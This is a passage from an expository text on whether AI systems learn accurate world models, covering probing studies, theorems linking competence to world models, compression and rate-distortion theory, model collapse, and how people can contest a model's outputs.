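| Steering | The random-walk network without its compass | Legal turns that seldom reach a distant destination |

### What still counts against fidelity

The wrong answers did reveal a wrong internal state, because the network placed the taxi at the wrong intersection on a correct map of the streets. The correct map doesn't help a user who needs directions. The location error is also not entirely separate from the map, because the network loses track of the taxi partly due to the way it stores the map.

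The repair also relied on the researchers calculating the taxi's true position from its moves and supplying it to the network at every step. This shows that the network can use its map when given the taxi's position, but not that it can work out the position itself. Even with this help, more than a quarter of rides with forced detours failed. The linear probes also got 10.8 percent of next intersections wrong, and it is unclear whether the errors lie in the probes or in the map.

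For the network trained on shortest routes, the pessimistic conclusion of 2024 largely holds. The averaging method identified only 12.7 percent of the intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. A trained probe read the network's position with 92 percent accuracy overall, compared with 54 percent for averaging. But changing the network's state along the probe's directions produced the right turn in only 20.5 percent of cases, fewer than with the averaged directions. The probe's high accuracy therefore overstated how much of a map the network could use.

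### Training a network to predict its next state

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so ordinary training gives it little reason to summarise a journey in a single state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add such a reason with a method called NextLat. During training, a small second network receives the main network's current state and the next token, and has to predict the main network's next state. The loss becomes

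next-token loss + λ₁ × error in the predicted state + λ₂ × difference in the token predictions that follow from the predicted and actual states,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the added terms. The researchers prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. They can discard the second network after training.

On the Manhattan random walks, NextLat raised the share of valid routes under heavy random detours from 85 to 95 percent, and the score on the same-place test from 0.65 to 0.71. The reconstructed map had fewer false streets, and most of them were local. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead also produced valid routes 95 percent of the time under these detours, but its same-place score was 0.64.

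Beckmann and colleagues compared the internal states of the NextLat network with those of an ordinary network of the same size. Probes identified the next intersection 94.8 percent of the time in the NextLat network and 81.9 percent in the ordinary one, and the NextLat network lost track of its position less than half as often. Yet when the researchers forced both networks to take the least likely legal turns, the NextLat network succeeded 78.5 percent of the time, only one point more than the ordinary one.

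A network can also behave better without having a better map. The ordinary network in this comparison was smaller than the one from 2024 and had trained for six times as long. It handled detours better than the 2024 network, although probes recovered its street connections slightly less accurately.

### From small networks to large language models

Othello and Manhattan have a fixed set of situations and exact rules, so researchers can check every state against the truth. A large language model of late 2026 covers far more subjects, and for most of them nobody has a complete map to compare with its states. So the percentages from the taxi network are weak evidence of how accurate such a model is.

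In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe an internal feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model from 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. When researchers amplified the feature, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz argue that such representations coexist with cruder shortcuts in the same model. A wrong answer could therefore come from a bad representation, from a failure to use a good one, or from a shortcut that bypasses it.

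Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed the same-place test only 21 percent of the time. It often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that allowed the same seating plans. This result is ambiguous after the taxi findings, although in 2024 it looked like evidence of an incoherent internal picture. The researchers saw only the answers, so the model may have represented the possible seating plans correctly and then made a mistake while checking the new statement.

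NextLat's benefits have also been smaller for ordinary language. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, it raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 58.8 to 59.2 percent. Teoh and colleagues suggest that a bigger effect may require larger models.

The effect of training data may matter more for large models. In both Othello and Manhattan, networks learned better maps from random moves than from purposeful ones, probably because random moves lead to places that experts and efficient drivers avoid. Most text is purposeful too, and writers return to the same places and subjects. A language model's map could therefore be good for the places and subjects people often write about and poor for others, but the variety of its training text may compensate. Researchers who wanted to find out which is true of a chatbot that gives bad directions would have to read and change its representation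 of the current location while it produces the faulty answer, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network.

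## Whether success at a task requires an accurate model

The taxi network trained on shortest routes had a poor map, yet it made almost no illegal turns until a detour took it somewhere unusual. Success at one narrow task is therefore weak evidence of an accurate model. Success at many different tasks may be stronger evidence, because a shortcut that works for one may fail at another.

### What a competent agent must contain

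*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, its choices determine an approximate model of its environment. An agent here is a rule that picks the next action based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

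The proof assumes that the agent sees the current state, never chooses at random, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach Corfe, then return to Burley", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

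Suppose a robot's attempts to drive from Burley to Corfe succeed with probability 0.7. Researchers tell it to press a red or a blue button and then make 100 attempts. Red wins if at most 60 attempts succeed, and blue wins if more than 60 do. A competent robot presses blue. The researchers repeat the test with other numbers in place of 60, and the robot switches to red at around 70, so they learn the probability without looking inside the robot.

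If P is the true probability, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the robot, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. Making this error ten times smaller would require goals a hundred times as deep. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error bound is about 0.015, so a competent agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

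The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about how large any probability is. If the agent takes the left road, its chances of success could be 90 percent on the left and 80 percent on the right, or 9 percent on the left and 8 percent on the right.

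Real agents do not meet the theorem's conditions, so the researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not show that an agent has internal states that stand for roads and towns, or that it uses such states to plan. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and every history would pass the same test. A network is far too small to hold such a table, but the theorem does not show what it holds instead.

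### Competence in only part of the world

Few agents are competent at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that chooses actions using only the current state and goal cannot stay within any fixed failure rate below 1 on goals of every depth, because small flaws compound. For example, if an agent has 99 percent of the best possible chance of succeeding at one step, it has less than 1 percent of the best possible chance of repeating that step 500 times.

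They therefore test one transition at a time, such as the drive from Burley to Corfe, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. If the agent passes with a failure rate below one half, the error for that transition is at most

[ 1 / (2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ] / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.007, compared with 0.065 under the earlier bound. The agent may still be completely wrong about roads that its successful journeys never use. The procedure also requires the true probability as an input, so people can only use it to certify agents in environments they already understand.

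### Payoff and truth

Biologists and psychologists have a similar dispute about perception. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash argue that natural selection favours animals that perceive payoffs over those that perceive the world as it is. Suppose an animal needs moderately salty water and sees every pool in one of two colours. If the colours separate less salty pools from saltier ones, both colours include good and bad pools. The animal does better if one colour means "about right" and the other means "too little or too much". But then fresh water and brine look the same, which is a case of merging.

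Hoffman, Prakash and colleagues also proved that perception tuned to payoffs beats accurate perception for nearly all possible payoff functions, if there are many possible percepts and every payoff function counts equally. Real payoffs are less arbitrary. More food is usually better than less, for example, so a percept that tracks this payoff also tracks the amount of food.

Marlene Berke and colleagues replied in 2022 that an animal's goals change while its perception mostly stays the same. A person may want a stick as firewood one day and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same. In their evolutionary simulations, perception became more truthful as the number of independent goals increased. An animal that drinks fresh water and bathes in brine to remove parasites needs to see the difference between them. They assume that one perceptual system serves all the goals. An animal with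 a separate system for each goal could manage by perceiving only payoffs, and would resemble the networks in the fragment view.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show mathematically how several goals can pin down one world. Many agents learn a value for each action, which is the reward they expect to collect after taking it. Suppose an action leads to Burley with probability p and otherwise to Corfe. If both towns are worth 0.5 for the agent's only goal, the action is worth 0.5 whatever p is, so the values reveal nothing about p. Now add a goal for which Burley is worth 0.9 and Corfe 0.4. If the agent values the action at 0.75, then

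0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.75,

and p must be 0.7. In a finite environment where chance plays a role, researchers generally need as many independent goals as there are states. If each action has only one possible result, a single goal is usually enough. The recovered model is only as accurate as the agent's values, although it can turn out better than they are.

The researchers tested this by training an agent to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The error in the agent's learned values was more than half as large as the variation in the true values, but the model recovered from them had an error of about 0.01 percent on the same scale. A controller trained entirely inside this model could reach a set speed almost as well as possible, although the agent had practised only reaching positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also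 had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

In another task, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on goals about position and another on goals about speed. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Both models were fairly accurate, but they shared most of their errors, so agents with quite different goals can have models that are wrong in the same ways.

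Success at many goals does not guarantee an accurate model if all the goals depend on appearances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the full state, but it still defines success by the true state. Cifuentes points out that if success depends only on what the agent observes, a perfect agent may not need to know the world. In the extreme case, where all states look the same, it needs to know nothing about them. The crime model that learned from police records is in a similar position.

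### Predicting planets without Newton's law

Kepler's ellipses describe only orbits, while Newton's law of gravitation also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how the network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples, rather than reading its internal states.

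Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly train the network on a small number of walks to predict the label of the position where each walk ends. Then they look at its predictions for other walks and repeat the process with new labels. If the network generalises by position, walks that end in the same place should get the same prediction, and walks that end in different places should often get different ones.

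The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² under Newton's law, where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different one in each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

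The test may have been too hard in one respect, because the positions contain little information about a planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. The positions do contain the distance, though, and three of the five formulas left it out. The network may not have learned any law, in which case the program was fitting formulas to errors.

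Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello. A transformer trained on games was no more likely than an untrained one to treat two move lists alike when they led to the same board (it scored 0.703, compared with 0.708). The networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. A network may use a board to choose moves without building on it when it learns a new task, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the accurate boards that other researchers found and changed inside Othello-GPT.

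In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with planets to three choices in the network's design and training. The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token with random starting numbers, so neighbouring positions began as unrelated as any two words. After training, a linear formula could recover only 86 percent of the variation in position from the tokens' numbers, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network therefore could not measure distance accurately, which it needed to do to compute gravitational force.

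More tokens made this problem worse. In a simpler experiment with waves, doubling the number of tokens multiplied the unexplained variation by about 2.5, while doubling the training data divided it by about 2.2. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors accumulated as the network predicted one position after another, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust to its own errors.

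The network still did not learn Newton's approach until the researchers reduced the number of past positions it could see. They compared networks that could see 100 past positions with networks that could see only two. Under Newton's law, two positions are enough to work out the next one if the time steps are small.

| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in force that a linear probe recovers | About 99.9% | About 90% |
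| Variation in the ellipse's dimensions that a linear probe recovers | About 90% | About 99.8% |
| Error when predicting far ahead | Higher | Lower |

The network with the longer memory seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and it predicts better because using many past positions helps to average out noise. Selecting networks by how well they predict would therefore favour Kepler's approach over Newton's. The simulated orbits really are ellipses, so the ellipse does not misrepresent them, but it would fail to predict the path of a spacecraft that fired its engine halfway round its orbit.

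The evidence for a Newtonian network is limited. Liu and colleagues used probes but did not test whether changing the network's representation of the force would change its predictions. Their data were also simpler, with one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass, so the pull on the planet depended only on its position.

### Testing whether a model keeps up with the world

Some agents contain a part that their designers call a world model. It turns observations into a list of numbers, or code, and predicts how the code will change after each action. In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, proposed two conditions for calling such a model faithful. Let E(s) be the code for the real state s, F(s, a) the real state after action a, and M the model's own prediction step. In simplified form, the conditions are:

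- M(E(s), a) = E(F(s, a)). Taking a step inside the model gives the same code as taking the step in the world and then encoding the result.
- E(s) = E(s′) only if s = s′. No two real states share a code.

Neither condition is enough alone. A model can always predict the next code correctly if it gives every town the same code, and it can give each town a separate code without representing where the roads go.

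To test the first condition, the researchers start the model from a real observation and have it predict the codes for a series of actions without further observations. They compare the predicted code with the code for what really happened. A score of 100 percent is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For the second condition, they train probes to read positions and speeds from the codes.

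They tested three systems on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging a pole upright by moving a cart. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to earn reward. TD-MPC2 learns to earn reward without reconstructing its observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own codes, and a separate planner uses its predictions. Each system received either exact positions and speeds or camera images.

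With images, TD-MPC2's score on the cart task after ten steps was 30 percent, compared with 97 percent with exact inputs, but it could still swing the pole up and balance it. LeWM scored 97 percent with images but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 with exact inputs. Swinging the pole up takes longer than the period over which LeWM's predictions were good.

TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor predictions because it looks only three steps ahead and relies on a learned estimate of the reward that will follow. When the researchers removed that estimate and planned with the predictions alone, the version with exact inputs still earned about 900, while the version with images earned about 400. The knowledge missing from the predictions may be in the estimate of future reward, which is where Letcher and colleagues found accurate models. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem,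 which does not require the information to be in the part that designers call the world model.

Images cause trouble partly because a single image does not show speed. Giving TD-MPC2 the true speeds raised its ten-step score from 30 to 81 percent but hardly changed its reward.

The researchers also examined a single TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks with exact inputs. Across the tasks, the correlation between reward and the score after 30 steps was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. On most of the walking tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with a score close to zero. This is compatible with the correlation of −0.98, which came from comparing networks of different sizes on one task. A better agent may well have a better model of its task, but its rewards on different tasks do not show which of them it models well.

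Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the systems succeeds by modelling its environment faithfully. This conclusion is too strong for LeWM with exact inputs, which scored 99.9 percent on the cart task after 30 steps. The second condition is also stricter than many purposes require, because any abstraction fails it, even a floor plan that omits the colour of the walls. The failures in prediction are more serious, because a model that cannot follow a swinging pole for 30 steps has lost information that matters to the task.

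### Models that run but describe another game

Language models can also write world models as text or computer code, which people can inspect directly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, November 2026) tested five language models by giving them descriptions of nine simple games. Each language model wrote a formal model of every game three times, listing the players, states, actions and probabilities. Of the 135 results, 134 passed mechanical checks, such as whether the probabilities added up to one, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own model of the game.

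The most common fault was adding structure. In a bidding game with two possible bids, Claude Opus 5 invented others, although the instructions ruled this out, and produced a 101-state model of the game. A planner using that model would choose a strategy for a different game. But in descriptions of open-ended situations, such as sharing scarce resources, four of the five language models more often left out things the researchers expected.

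Some mismatches may be reasonable alternatives, because one game can have several good descriptions. Agreement varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some descriptions were ambiguous. The comparison covered only the first three moves, so even an exact match does not rule out a later error. Still, passing the mechanical checks was weak evidence of accuracy, as a taxi network's legal turns were.

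### When success is good evidence

Success with many goals is better evidence of an accurate model than success with one, if the goals depend on different features of the world. Questions about which of the four towns lies further east, for example, test only their order from west to east. Graders also have to check results against the world, because a model can satisfy a mistaken grader without being accurate.

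Long tasks require a more accurate model because small errors have time to grow. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tests, a two-jointed arm could reach its target by planning one step at a time, so its success was weak evidence that the model could predict the arm's movements. Swinging up a pole without a learned estimate of future reward took plans of at least 20 steps, and poor predictions over that many steps led to failure.

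Changing an agent's environment can reveal gaps in its model that testing it on more goals would not. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can achieve every goal in its environment without knowing which of two linked things causes the other. Suppose a warning light and a barrier at a level crossing always change together. An agent could plan any journey across without knowing whether the light controls the barrier. If someone disconnects the light, the agent needs that knowledge to predict what the barrier will do. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that agents able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned what causes what.

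Success at a task is evidence of accuracy only about the parts of the world that the success depended on. If a chatbot can repair unfamiliar programs over many steps, and the programs then run correctly, it probably has accurate information about how software behaves, but it may still put Denby in the wrong country.

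## What compression keeps and what it loses

A chatbot that is accurate about software but puts Denby in the wrong country has kept some of the information in its training text and lost or distorted the rest. Some loss is unavoidable. The smallest Llama-2 model, for example, takes up about 14 gigabytes, while its training text takes up several thousand. Information theory, the mathematics of compression, helps explain which information a model is likely to keep.

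### Why predicting text is compressing it

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* how a model that predicts text can be used to compress text without losing any of it. The method, arithmetic coding, turns a text into one number between 0 and 1. It divides this range among the possible first letters in proportion to the model's probabilities for them. In their example, the model gives "A" a probability of 45 percent, so texts that start with "A" get the range from 0 to 0.45. After "A", the model gives "I" a probability of 60 percent, so "AI" gets 60 percent of that range, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the range. The compressed file is a short binary number that identifies the final range, and anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the text.

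The width of the final range is the probability of the whole text, and each halving of the width costs about one more bit. The length of the file in bits is therefore roughly

Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A token with a probability of 90 percent adds 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1 percent adds 6.6. The same sum is the loss that pretraining reduces, so a model that predicts a text better also compresses it into a smaller file.

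A language model's predictions can even be used to compress images and audio. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4 percent. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5 percent, and FLAC, a format designed for audio, reduced the recordings to 30.3 percent. Chinchilla's figures leave out the size of the model. A version of Llama-2 reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its original size, but the compressed file and the model together took up about 14 times as much space as the original.

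This method loses nothing, because the file records every point where the text departed from the model's predictions. A chatbot has only the model, so it can reproduce what it learned to predict but not the details that only the file would have recorded.

### The blurry JPEG dispute

The best-known account of what compression loses is the writer Ted Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), which describes a German construction company whose photocopier changed a floor plan. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier stored similar-looking parts of an image only once, and it had treated the three labels as the same. This is the error called merging in the example of the four towns. The copied labels were sharp, so there was no blur to warn the reader that two of them were wrong.

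Chiang argues that a language model is a lossy copy of the web, like a heavily compressed photograph, and that its fabricated answers are compression artifacts like the copier's wrong labels. The model fills gaps with plausible text, so a reader can find the errors only by comparing the answers with the original. He also thinks the loss makes models look cleverer than they are, because a program that can only paraphrase seems like a student who has understood the material, while one that quoted web pages word for word would seem like a search engine.

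Chiang accepts that compression could require understanding. The best way to compress a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. But GPT-3 got only about 10 percent of sums with five-digit numbers right and didn't seem to carry the 1, so he concludes that it had learned a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

That evidence was about one model from 2020, and much smaller networks have since learned rules of this kind when their training data were full of them. In a 2026 experiment, Konstantin Krestnikov trained a network with 418 million weights on correct solutions to school mathematics problems. On new problems, the right answer received 99.4 percent of the combined probability that the network assigned to it and a set of plausible wrong answers.

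In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman agrees with Chiang that language models are compressors but denies that this rules out representations, because compression may be how representations form. Suppose the straight road from Alton to Denby had a thousand towns on it. There would be 499,500 distances between pairs of towns, but a list of 1,000 positions would be enough to calculate them all. If a network had to answer questions about these distances but had too little room to store each one, it might learn to store a map instead.

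The two arguments are compatible, since Chiang is mostly concerned with understanding and Yetman takes no position on that. They also apply to different information. Positions on a road follow a pattern, so storing the pattern saves space. The area of a room can't be worked out from anything else on the plan, so a compressor must either store it or lose it. A model of limited size should therefore be most reliable on facts that follow a pattern or that many texts repeat, and least reliable on arbitrary details that few texts mention.

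### How the error measure decides who is misdescribed

When some loss is unavoidable, the best code depends on how one counts errors. The rate–distortion function R(D) gives the smallest number of bits per item that can keep the average error at or below D:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all descriptions X̂ with an average error of at most D.

Here X is the truth, and I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the description provides about the truth. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, works out the simplest case, a yes-or-no property where every error costs the same. If a share p of the items have the property, and D is no larger than p or 1 − p, then

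R(D) = H(p) − H(D), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H(p) is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the property without any errors.

Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 have some trait. A perfect record needs H(0.1), or 0.47 bits per person, where H is the binary entropy function. With no bits, the best guess is that nobody has the trait, which is wrong for the 10 percent who do. Halving the average error to 5 percent takes H(0.1) − H(0.05), or about 0.18 bits per person. At that rate, the optimal code is still wrong about 47 percent of people with the trait, compared with 0.3 percent of people without it.

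If missing someone who has the trait counts as nine times as bad as wrongly giving someone the trait, the best code of the same size makes more than three times as many errors as before, but most of them give the trait to people who lack it.

| Code | Bits per person | Holders described wrongly, out of 100 | Others described wrongly, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for everybody | 0 | 100 | 0 |
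| Best code if all errors cost the same | 0.18 | 47 | 3 |
| Best code if missing a holder costs nine times as much | 0.18 | 5 | 163 |

The number of bits limits how accurate a description can be, and the choice of error measure determines which people it misdescribes. That choice, like a mapmaker's choice of projection, depends on what the description is for.

A common check would miss the problem in the second row. That code labels about 56 people "yes" and 944 "no", and 95 percent of each set of labels are correct. An auditor who checked only how often each label was correct would find no difference between them. The auditor would see the problem by counting how many of the people who have the trait were labeled "no".

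These figures describe an ideal code that covers many people at once, and a trained network is not an ideal code. But pretraining resembles the case where all errors count equally, because it gives every token the same weight, no matter how much harm an error would do. People who rarely appear in the text therefore have little effect on the loss. *Gone With the Bits*, a 2025 paper on neural networks that compress photographs of faces into very small files, reports racial bias in the results.

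### Whether compression favours the truth

If a model saves space by finding patterns, it might give true statements a higher probability, because they fit together and mistakes often do not. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this idea by training small transformers from scratch on problems in algebra, arithmetic and calculus, with equal numbers of correct and false solutions. In one condition the errors were random, and in another they followed a coherent rule, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov then compared the probabilities the models gave to a correct and a false solution of the same problem.

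In the first version of the paper, from March, the smallest models preferred the correct solution in 83 percent of pairs when the errors were random, but in only 47 percent when the errors followed one rule. When false rules were picked at random for each problem, the figure rose to 78 percent with two rules and 88 percent with ten. The models seemed to prefer the correct solution more often as the errors became harder to compress.

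In November, Krestnikov withdrew that conclusion because the test was biased. Suppose half the training texts give 56 as the answer to 7 × 8, and the other half are split evenly among five wrong answers. A model that only copies these frequencies has no tendency to favor true answers, but it gives 56 a probability of 50 percent and each wrong answer 10 percent, so it rates 56 as more likely in every pair.

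The revised test adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers the error generator could have produced, so a network that only copied frequencies would give the correct answer a share of exactly 50 percent. Networks with 86 million weights gave it a 59 percent share when the errors were random, whereas in the earlier paired test they had favored it in 87 percent of pairs. Smaller networks did not favor the correct answer in the main experiment, though some of them may not have learned the mathematics. When the errors followed one coherent false rule, the share was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to differences in the length of the answers. Adding more false rules no longer helped, and the share fell from 48 percent with one rule to 39 percent with ten.

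When the false solutions followed a coherent rule, the models preferred whichever kind of solution was more common in the training data. The smallest models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when it made up 60 percent of the training data, and in 90 percent when it made up 80 percent. The original test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer.

Adding contradicting observations to some of the training texts did not help either, at least in the March version. In one of Krestnikov's examples, the false rule gave 10 × 5 as 40, and the text then reported a count of 50 objects. On plain problems, the models still preferred the correct answer only about half the time. The false rule was always wrong by a predictable amount, so a model could learn the size of the error as another pattern.

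A widespread misconception is more like a coherent rule than a random error, because most people who hold it repeat the same thing. If 80 percent of texts wrongly put Denby in the western country, these results give no reason to expect pretraining to correct the error. Scattered mistakes are less dangerous. If half the texts give the right population for Denby and the others all give different wrong figures, the right figure is still the model's most likely answer. The bias that made the March test misleading therefore helps a user who asks for the population, even if the model doesn't favour answers for being true.

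The experiments used artificial mathematics problems and networks with at most about 3 billion weights and no post-training. Real misconceptions may also conflict with many other facts in less regular ways, which could make them harder for a model to learn. But the results are evidence against the idea that compression alone separates truth from error, because compression favours regular patterns and falsehoods can be regular too.

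### How people and models group things

People also compress information. The word "bird" covers thousands of species, but people still consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models trade off compactness against meaning the way people do. It compares people's judgements of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from 1970s psychology experiments, with the internal states of more than 40 models.

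The researchers sorted each model's states for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. At the best layer, the clusters' agreement with the human categories was typically about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, which matched or beat the scores of models a hundred times larger. In a model whose training the researchers could follow, most of the agreement appeared within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

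The models' representations matched human judgments much less closely within categories. The researchers measured how close a model's representation of each item, such as "robin", was to its representation of the category, such as "bird", and compared the results with people's ratings of how typical each item was. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. The layers that separated the categories best generally did worse on this test than the input layer.

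To compare the overall trade, Shani and colleagues gave each way of grouping the items a score, where lower is better:

score = I(X; C) + β × average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group.

The first term is how many bits of information an item's group, C, gives about which item it is. With eight items in two groups of four, it is 1 bit. The second term measures how spread out each group is, and β sets its weight. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively at the expense of meaning, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are more useful for flexible reasoning.

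The score is weak evidence for this. K-means, the method that produced the clusters, works by reducing the second term, and the distances come from the model's own states, so human categories were almost bound to look less compact regardless of what the model had kept. The scores also had no clear relation to the models' results on a standard test of knowledge.

The weak match on typicality is better evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that models lack the information. A model could record how typical a robin is along some direction that has little effect on the distance between "robin" and "bird". Researchers could test this by training a probe on people's typicality ratings and then running an intervention.

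### How rare things get lost

When compression has to discard information, discarding what rarely occurs loses the least on average. Rare information can be lost this way inside a network's layers, when a network learns to tell categories apart, and when one model learns from another's output.

Elhage and colleagues' toy models, which gave the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, show the effect inside a layer. Each network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then tries to reconstruct it as

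x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b),

where W and b are learned numbers. The loss is the squared error for each feature, multiplied by the importance the researchers gave it. If a feature has the value 1 in one input out of 1,000 and is otherwise 0, a network that always outputs 0 for it has an average squared error of only 0.001. For a feature present in one input out of ten, the error would be 0.1.

Rarity can also help features survive compression, since rare features seldom interfere with each other. A rare feature among common ones is the most likely to be lost, because storing it would cause interference whenever the common ones appear.

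In classification, the corresponding effect is minority collapse, which Fang, He, Long and Su described in 2021. Suppose a network learns from 10,000 photographs each of cats and dogs but only 10 each of otters and stoats. Telling otters from stoats affects the loss on only 20 of the 20,020 photographs. In a simplified mathematical model of the last layers, Fang and colleagues found that when the imbalance is large enough, the directions the classifier uses for the rare classes become identical. The network can then distinguish the rare animals from cats and dogs, but not from each other. Showing the rare examples more often during training can prevent this.

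Language models seem to have a milder version of this problem. Bangachev and colleagues inferred that the representations of rare words contain extra noise, which would make those words harder to tell apart without merging them completely.

Model collapse happens when models learn from text that other models wrote. Suppose one text in 100 mentions an unusual custom, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100 new texts. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the custom. If none does, a second model trained only on those texts cannot learn about it, and neither can any model trained on the second model's output. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that this repeated training first removes the rare parts of the original data and eventually leaves little variety. Chiang had earlier compared the process to making photocopies of photocopies.

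How much training on model output harms a model depends on what else is in the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that errors stayed limited when researchers added model output to the original data instead of replacing it. But in 2025, Dohmatob and colleagues found that in a simplified statistical model, even a small fixed share of artificial data could stop larger datasets from improving the result.

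Chiang said his analogy would no longer apply once models wrote text as good as the text they had learned from, and his test was whether companies were willing to train new models on that output. Developers already train models on answers written by models in mathematics and computer code, but there a program checks the answers, which adds information that the model's output alone doesn't contain. A model's description of a small town's customs has no such check, so if the description loses a detail, training on it will not bring the detail back.

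## How people described by a model can contest it

Contestation means that people affected by a model challenge its data, categories, outputs or use, and have some power to change them. For example, if a model loses a detail about a small town's customs, residents could supply it. But if nobody has to listen to them, the model may still not be corrected, even when they can prove it wrong.

### What people can challenge

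Suppose a housing office that serves Northside and Southside gives a risk score to each person who applies for a flat. The scoring program was trained on police records, which show twice as many offences in Northside only because Northside has twice as many patrols. People could challenge the program in six ways.

| What they challenge | Example | What they need to know | Who can bring the challenge |
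|---|---|---|---|
| An output about one person | The score counts the arrest of somebody with the same name | The applicant's own record and how it affected the score | The applicant |
| The data | Police record more of Northside's offences | Patrol numbers and a survey of victims | Residents as a group, researchers or a regulator |
| The categories | The program counts a scuffle between teenagers as violence | The definitions and the cases they cover | People the definition affects, though only its authors can change it |
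| The measure of error | Developers treated refusing a good tenant as no worse than accepting a bad one | How often each error happens, and to whom | Groups that suffer most of the errors |
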